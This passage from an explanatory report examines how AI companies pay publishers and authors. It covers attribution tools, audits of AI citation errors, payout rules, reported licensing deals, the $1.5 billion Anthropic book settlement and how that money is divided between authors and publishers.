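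The developer pays a licensing fee, which STIM divides according to the number of works used, the size of the developer's business and other factors. Members also receive a share of revenue from the model and the music it produces. Sureel's software estimates what percentage of a generated song came from each training work. It has to run during training, when it builds a numerical profile of each work's effect. This avoids the hardest version of the problem, reconstructing influence afterwards, but it also means the licence can't cover existing generators such as Suno and Udio, whose makers trained them without Sureel.

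Sureel's technology is proprietary. The public description cites a patent but gives no error rate or comparison with retrained models, and the licence was too new to have produced examples of payments, so songwriters have to trust the percentages. Secrecy makes the scores harder to manipulate, but a collective that uses a formula to divide other people's money will need to let an outsider test it. STIM could start by retraining a small model without one composer's works and publishing how far Sureel's estimate was from the result.

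ProRata, an American company, divides revenue from its answer engine, Gist, among publishers according to its own estimate of what each article contributed. Making that estimate is an easier problem than Sureel's because Gist writes from a library of licensed articles, so ProRata can compare an answer with a limited set of known documents.

### Does the link go to the right place?

AI services have often credited sources incorrectly, though credit seems much simpler than tracing. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools. Its researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the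 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity, the most accurate, was wrong on 37 percent and Grok 3 on 94 percent. Some tools linked to copies on other sites, which sent readers to the wrong publisher.

A second audit tested something closer to ordinary use than identifying excerpts. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They reported in October 2025 that 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. Companies have since replaced the systems tested in both audits, so error rates may be much lower now.

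Even a correct citation credits the wrong newsroom if the chatbot read another outlet's rewrite of the original story. In the French study of online news, only 3.4 percent of documents named the competitor they had copied, so a chatbot usually has no attribution to trace back to the original.

Readers rarely click the links anyway. The observational study of Google searches found that people clicked a source cited in an AI summary on about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. At 50 cents a reader, the newspaper needs 160,000 visits to recover the $80,000 it spent on the water investigation. If 1 percent of readers clicked and every click went to the newspaper, the story would have to appear in 16 million answers, far more than a mid-sized city could generate.

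Credit can still replace payment for a source that has other income. A city health department that publishes advice on lead wants residents to follow it, and benefits whether or not they visit its site. A law firm's explanation of tenants' rights is partly an advertisement, so being named helps the firm even if nobody clicks through. Credit also helps the public, regardless of who profits, by letting readers check an answer. Justice Holmes's remedy of express credit would correct a false impression about who did the reporting, but it wouldn't fund that reporting.

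For an ordinary newspaper, then, credit is a poor substitute for payment, though payment systems need it to identify whom to pay. If an AI service owed a fee for each citation, it could save money by citing less. The Internet Licensing Collective avoids this problem by basing its fee on revenue.

### What each payout rule rewards

This example again uses the $120 from the water answers, but now the rival also publishes its rewrite on a second site under another name, and every page contributes to every answer.

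| Payout rule | Newspaper | Rival | Health site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per site, or per page retrieved: rival has one site | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| The same rules: rival has two sites | $30 | $60 | $30 |
| Shapley shares: rival has one site | $35 | $35 | $50 |
| Shapley shares: rival has two sites | $22.50 | $45 | $52.50 |

The extra site raises the rival's income under every rule, by half under equal or per-page payment and by 29 percent under Shapley shares. Perfect tracing protects the health site, which nobody copied, but the newspaper bears the whole cost of the duplicate. Under every rule, the newspaper earns no more than a rival that spent an hour on the story.

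Equal payment costs little to administer and needs no tracing, which suits a fund meant to keep many small sources operating. Because payment depends only on membership, a collective using it would have to check that each member is a real and separate publisher.

Paying publishers each time an AI system retrieves their pages would give them reason to split one investigation into ten short pages, each answering a likely question, and to publish quick rewrites of whatever people are asking about. They could also use bots to ask chatbots questions that only their pages answer. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician with using bots to stream AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. SoundCloud, a music service, divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played, so a fake account can divert no more than its own fee. An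 AI company could limit fraud the same way with subscriptions, though not with free users.

Under this rule, the AI company also has an incentive to underreport or to prefer free pages. Charging it a fixed share of revenue removes most of that incentive.

Payment by estimated influence would encourage publishers to produce whatever scores well, such as short fragments if the estimate favours them. The research doesn't yet justify dividing large sums this way for language models. Cruder measures, such as audience or the number of professional works registered, are also inaccurate, but members can see how they work and argue about them.

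Paying the outlet that first published the facts could make up for some of the newspaper's loss. The French researchers' software could already identify which outlet broke a story. A collective could do the same for its members and pass part of the fee for a rewrite to the newsroom that broke the story, much as ASCAP pays the songwriter when another band plays the song. Members would have to agree to this by contract, since nobody owns the facts. The rule would also need to protect reporters who confirmed the story for themselves, and it would give newsrooms a reason to rush out rumours to be first.

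## How much AI companies pay, and who receives it

Most of the money AI companies have paid for sources so far has come through private contracts, and the two sides rarely publish the price. The best-known figures come from journalists who spoke to people familiar with the terms.

*Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list in the trade publication Press Gazette. It includes Meta's agreement with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. It also repeats estimates by the Indian trade site E4m of what OpenAI might pay the Indian Express Group and Bennett, Coleman, which publishes The Times of India. The table adds other widely reported deals and one court settlement.

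| Payer | Recipient | Value | Basis | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | News Corp | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Press report | Use in Meta's AI products |
| OpenAI | News Corp | About $50 million a year for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Press report | Answers and product development |
| Google | Reddit | About $60 million a year | Press report | Training and a live feed of posts |
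| Amazon | The New York Times | $20 million to $25 million a year | Press report | Training, and excerpts in answers |
| OpenAI | Bennett, Coleman | About $5 million a year | Press estimate | Terms not public |
| OpenAI | Indian Express Group | About $3 million a year | Press estimate | Terms not public |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins | $5,000 a book for three years | Press report | Training |
| Anthropic | Owners of about 480,000 books | $1.5 billion, once | Court order | Past copying of pirated books |

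Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that licensing for AI training is becoming a smaller part of what publishers sell. That makes commercial sense, since developers must keep buying fresh articles but not an archive.

Meta's maximum payment of $50 million is small for News Corp, at about 0.6 percent of its revenue of about $8.45 billion in the year to June 2025. The payment matters more to profit, because supplying existing articles costs almost nothing. It would add 3.5 percent to News Corp's preferred measure of operating profit, which was about $1.4 billion that year. A regional newspaper with $10 million in revenue that got the same 0.6 percent would receive $60,000, three-quarters of the cost of its water investigation.

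Some publishers report licensing income as part of a larger total. The magazine publisher People Inc. had $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Because Apple News is a news app, the AI portion is smaller than that total. Davies quotes the company's chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, calling the Meta agreement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Under such a contract, the amount People Inc. earns doesn't depend on how often Meta's assistant uses its articles.

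Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thinks the big agreements are slowing and warns publishers still waiting for one that "the line may have stopped moving". That may be too pessimistic, since Condé Nast's deal with Meta came to light a month later, and Tobitt lists CNN and the British newspaper group Reach as new signings for Google. Lawsuits sometimes lead to deals too, as when the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement. More than 30 American local newspaper owners, with about 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

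### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment on the list is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, rather than a licence fee. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that companies could train AI on books they had bought but could not take pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had downloaded about five million books from the pirate site LibGen and two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror, so it faced a trial over the piracy alone.

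The settlement covered few of the seven million files. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that a book had to have a standard identifying number and be registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it. Registration within three months of publication also qualified. The lawyers also removed duplicates and foreign editions, which left 482,460 books.

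Statutory damages for wilful infringement run from $750 to $150,000 a work, so a jury could in principle have awarded anything from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested. The novelist Courtney Milan worked out what was left for each book:

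| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for claimants | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed books | $3,127 each |

The deductions take about 8 percent, a little less than ASCAP keeps. Owners claimed 91 percent of the listed books, while Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts typical participation in class actions below 10 percent. This suggests that a payer can find most book owners if the sum is worth the trouble. A list of registered books and addresses from more than 170 publishers helped the administrator, but nobody has such a list for blog posts.

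Three outside law firms have filed two appeals over the fees, and a class member has filed a late appeal over the terms. The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the week of November 23 for the first payments, at about 70 percent of each award. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they went out that week at $2,203.56 a book. The rest will be paid after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Owners who disagree about their shares of a book have to wait for a later round.

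In their settlement with Anthropic, authors gave up only claims about past copying, up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over what Claude writes or over anything Anthropic does later, and they have not licensed future training. Faisal makes a common mistake in describing the settlement as putting a price on the text used to train Claude. Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own suits.

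HarperCollins's agreement with Microsoft is better evidence of what a willing buyer pays for training, because it covers only authors who agree. But the $5,000 per book in that agreement is far more than a share by length would be. If Meta had divided $1 billion among the sources of Llama 3 by length, the newspaper's story would have earned 9 cents and a 100,000-word novel about $9, which is less than 1/500 of the HarperCollins price. Microsoft presumably wanted recent, well-edited books, and a developer that valued all text equally would never pay so much. Multiplying the price by the number of books in a training set therefore wouldn't give a sound estimate of what a developer would owe.

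### Charging by the page

Search engines used to send publishers visitors in return for crawling their pages. According to Brookings, Google crawled two pages for each visitor it sent at the turn of the century. By mid-2025, the network company Cloudflare counted 14 pages crawled per visitor for Google and about 1,700 for OpenAI. That July, Cloudflare began testing a scheme called pay per crawl.

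Cloudflare's system uses a long-neglected part of the web's basic protocol. When an AI company's crawler asks for a page, Cloudflare's server instead returns code 402, "Payment Required", with a price. If the crawler asks again and accepts the price, the server delivers the page, and Cloudflare bills the AI company and passes the money to the site. In the first version, each site set one price for all its pages, so the newspaper would have charged as much for a weather forecast as for the water investigation.

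*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide to four ways publishers can be paid, published by Prebid, an organization that maintains software for selling online advertising. The lowest price is a tenth of a cent per page. At that price, if ten AI companies each fetched a newspaper's lead story every hour for a month, the newspaper would earn $7.20. A company that copied the paper's whole archive of 500,000 articles would pay $500, once. The newspaper would need 80 million paid fetches to recover the cost of an $80,000 investigation.

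The newspaper could charge more, but a crawler's operator can refuse to pay and may be able to get a rival's rewrite for free. A per-page fee also doesn't cover later uses of a stored copy. The scheme is probably more useful for discouraging crawlers than for raising money.

Marketplaces are meant to charge for use instead. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who used to work with publishers for Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, whereas Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. Microsoft's marketplace lets publishers set their terms and pays them according to use. Perplexity announced a $42.5 million fund in August 2025 and promised publishers 80 percent of the revenue from a $5 monthly subscription. The $42.5 million was a budget, so it doesn't show how much publishers have earned.

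ProRata shows advertisements beside Gist's answers and gives publishers half the revenue, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026). Half is a generous share, but the amount publishers receive depends on how much each answer earns. If advertisers paid 2 cents per answer and six publishers split half of that equally, each publisher would receive about $83 from 50,000 answers.

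Veseling reports that John Boyden of the Internet Licensing Collective says compensation is "effectively zero" for the vast majority of publishers. Boyden is selling an alternative, so he has reason to stress this.

### The estimate of 15 to 35 percent

Supporters of collective licensing expect much larger sums. Mather Economics, a consultancy, estimates that collective licences could bring publishers between 15 and 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. It also says this market could overtake American display advertising within three years. Mather published the report on November 12, 2026, the day Guaglione described the collective's first licence, which was with Yahoo. Mather sells analysis to publishers, who would benefit from a high figure, so its assumptions deserve attention.

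Mather combined the annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic with an economic model that uses scaling laws for training data. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how an AI model's errors fall as developers train it on more text. Economists can use such a formula to calculate a payment for data by estimating how much a company's revenue depends on it. For instance, if 10 percent less data would cut revenue by 2 percent, the owners of the data would receive about 20 percent of revenue in a textbook competitive market.

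A calculation of that kind estimates the value of all the text, and publishers own only part of it. If all the text earned 25 percent of revenue, and the fifteen large news groups in Ziff Davis's count had written a tenth of the text, they would receive 2.5 percent of revenue.

The estimate is also a poor guide to what a buyer can be made to pay. A developer that could use the same text for free under fair use would offer much less than the text is worth to it. Even if it needed permission, it could do without any single publisher. Both companies also earn a great deal from tools that write software, and newspapers contribute much less to those tools than programmers do.

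Scaling laws also don't match what the collective sells, because they describe training and Yahoo's licence covers retrieval. A publisher's work may be worth more in retrieval than in training, but a scaling law can't measure how much more.

Music offers a rough comparison. American radio stations pay about 2 percent of their revenue to each of ASCAP and BMI, while Spotify pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the owners of recordings and songs together. Spotify sells little besides music and other recordings, while a radio station also sells talk, news and local advertising. An AI search engine for news probably depends on publishers more than radio depends on music but less than Spotify does, and an AI coding assistant probably depends on them much less than radio depends on music. Applying one percentage to a company's entire revenue ignores these differences between products.

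Boyden has called AI licensing a $100 billion opportunity. To pay that much each year, AI companies would need annual revenue of $286 billion at Mather's highest rate or $667 billion at its lowest.

### A few large recipients

Most publishers have no licensing deals with AI companies. Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) finds that local newspapers, regional broadcasters, publishers in languages other than English and many specialist outlets are largely absent from the market. The publishers with deals mostly have famous brands and lawyers who can negotiate. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's agreement with OpenAI good business but an exception. He says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely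 kidding themselves".

Money from photocopying licences is shared more widely. The body that distributes British publishers' share of collective licensing income pays them over £50 million ($66.5 million) a year, according to Digiday. Meta alone may pay News Corp three-quarters of that amount each year.

Collectives can still pay their members very unequally. According to figures published by the copyright scholar Martin Kretschmer, Britain's music society divided about £20 million among 15,500 songwriters in 1994. Fewer than a tenth of them received about four-fifths of the money, and more than half got less than £100, because a few songs get most of the plays. But obscure songwriters had the same licence as stars, and a song that suddenly became popular would earn more without renegotiation. By contrast, a local newspaper with no AI deal earns nothing however often a chatbot uses its work.

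Large publishers have good reasons to keep dealing directly with AI companies. They receive the whole fee, and a collective's common formula might undervalue their journalism.

### What reaches the people who wrote it

When a newspaper licenses its articles to an AI company, its reporters may receive none of the money. Under American law, the employer owns the copyright in what employees write for their jobs, so staff reporters have nothing to license. They could bargain for a share through a union. In Europe, the press publishers' right entitles journalists to an appropriate share of the income it brings, and Le Monde has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its AI licensing revenue. If a newspaper with 500 journalists divided a quarter of a $5 million annual deal equally among them, each would receive $2,500 a year.

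In the 1990s, The New York Times and other publishers sold their archives to electronic databases such as LexisNexis without asking the freelancers whose articles were in them. Jonathan Tasini, president of the National Writers Union, sued, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the freelancers. Writers in a related class action did not receive their settlement money, about $9 million for some 2,500 people, until 2018. By then, publishers had long since rewritten their standard contracts to take electronic rights as well. A freelancer who signed one of those contracts may have little claim to a share of the money from an AI deal today.

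Book authors usually keep their copyright and license it to a publisher, so they have a stronger position. In the Anthropic settlement, authors and publishers of general and university-press books share each payment equally unless they claim a different split. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reports that the lawyers made the equal split the default because they could not read every contract. For educational books, the contracts determine the split. Self-published authors and those who have recovered their rights receive the full payment.

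An author who receives half of the $3,127 gets $1,564. Writer Beware estimates that Bloomsbury, the British publisher of Harry Potter, stands to receive about $21 million for its 14,087 titles on the list. Many authors resent the split. One complained that a publisher would take half the money for two books after failing to register three others, which left the author with no payment for those three. The Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to pay authors for books the publishers had failed to register and to give up claims on books long out of print.

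Publishers can defend an equal split by noting that many contracts already divide the proceeds of copyright lawsuits that way, and that half is much more than an author's usual royalty on a sale. But a publisher that prints a book pays for editing, paper and distribution, while one that licenses a finished book to Microsoft mostly negotiates a contract, as a literary agent does. Agents normally take 15 percent, which would leave the author $4,250 of HarperCollins's $5,000 a book instead of $2,500.

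ASCAP pays songwriters their half of royalties directly, so a music publisher can't keep it to recover an advance. The Anthropic settlement also pays each claimant separately. Most deals with AI companies lack this protection. When an AI company pays a newspaper group a lump sum, the money reaches writers only if the group passes it on.

European courts have gone further for levies. Belgium used to divide its levy on copying equipment equally between authors and publishers. The collecting society Reprobel asked Hewlett-Packard for €49.20 on each multifunction printer it sold, and Hewlett-Packard went to court. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that the levy compensates people for legal limits on their exclusive right to control copying. The EU's 2001 copyright directive gave that right to authors but not to publishers. The court ruled that a country could not give publishers part of the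 authors' compensation without ensuring that authors benefited from it, at least indirectly.

The German collecting society VG Wort had also been giving publishers up to half of its income. The copyright scholar Martin Vogel sued it, and in 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled in his favour. It held that VG Wort could pay only people who held the rights to the money, and that publishing a work did not by itself give publishers those rights. The society then demanded that publishers return several years of payments, and some small presses warned that they might close.

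Legislators then restored much of the publishers' income. Belgium gave publishers a separate right to payment. The EU's 2019 directive let countries give publishers a share if an author has transferred or licensed a right to them. Under Germany's 2021 law, authors receive at least two-thirds unless the collecting society decides otherwise.

These rulings apply when the law permits copying and orders compensation, as it would under an AI levy. They don't apply to licences, because a publisher that owns the rights is selling rights of its own. European publishers can currently opt out of text mining under Article 4 of the 2019 directive and then sell permission, and their contracts with authors determine who receives the income. According to Rijo (2026), a University of Amsterdam paper argues that this income may bypass creators, and considers levies and "residual rights" as remedies (*AI licensing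 fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*).

A residual right is a claim to payment that authors keep after signing over their copyright. Under European law, authors and performers who transfer the rental right in a film or record remain entitled to fair payment, and they cannot give up that entitlement by contract. A similar right over AI training would let a novelist with a bad contract collect some payment. It would also add a second payment to the price of every licence, and a developer that found the total too high could instead use books whose authors had no such right.
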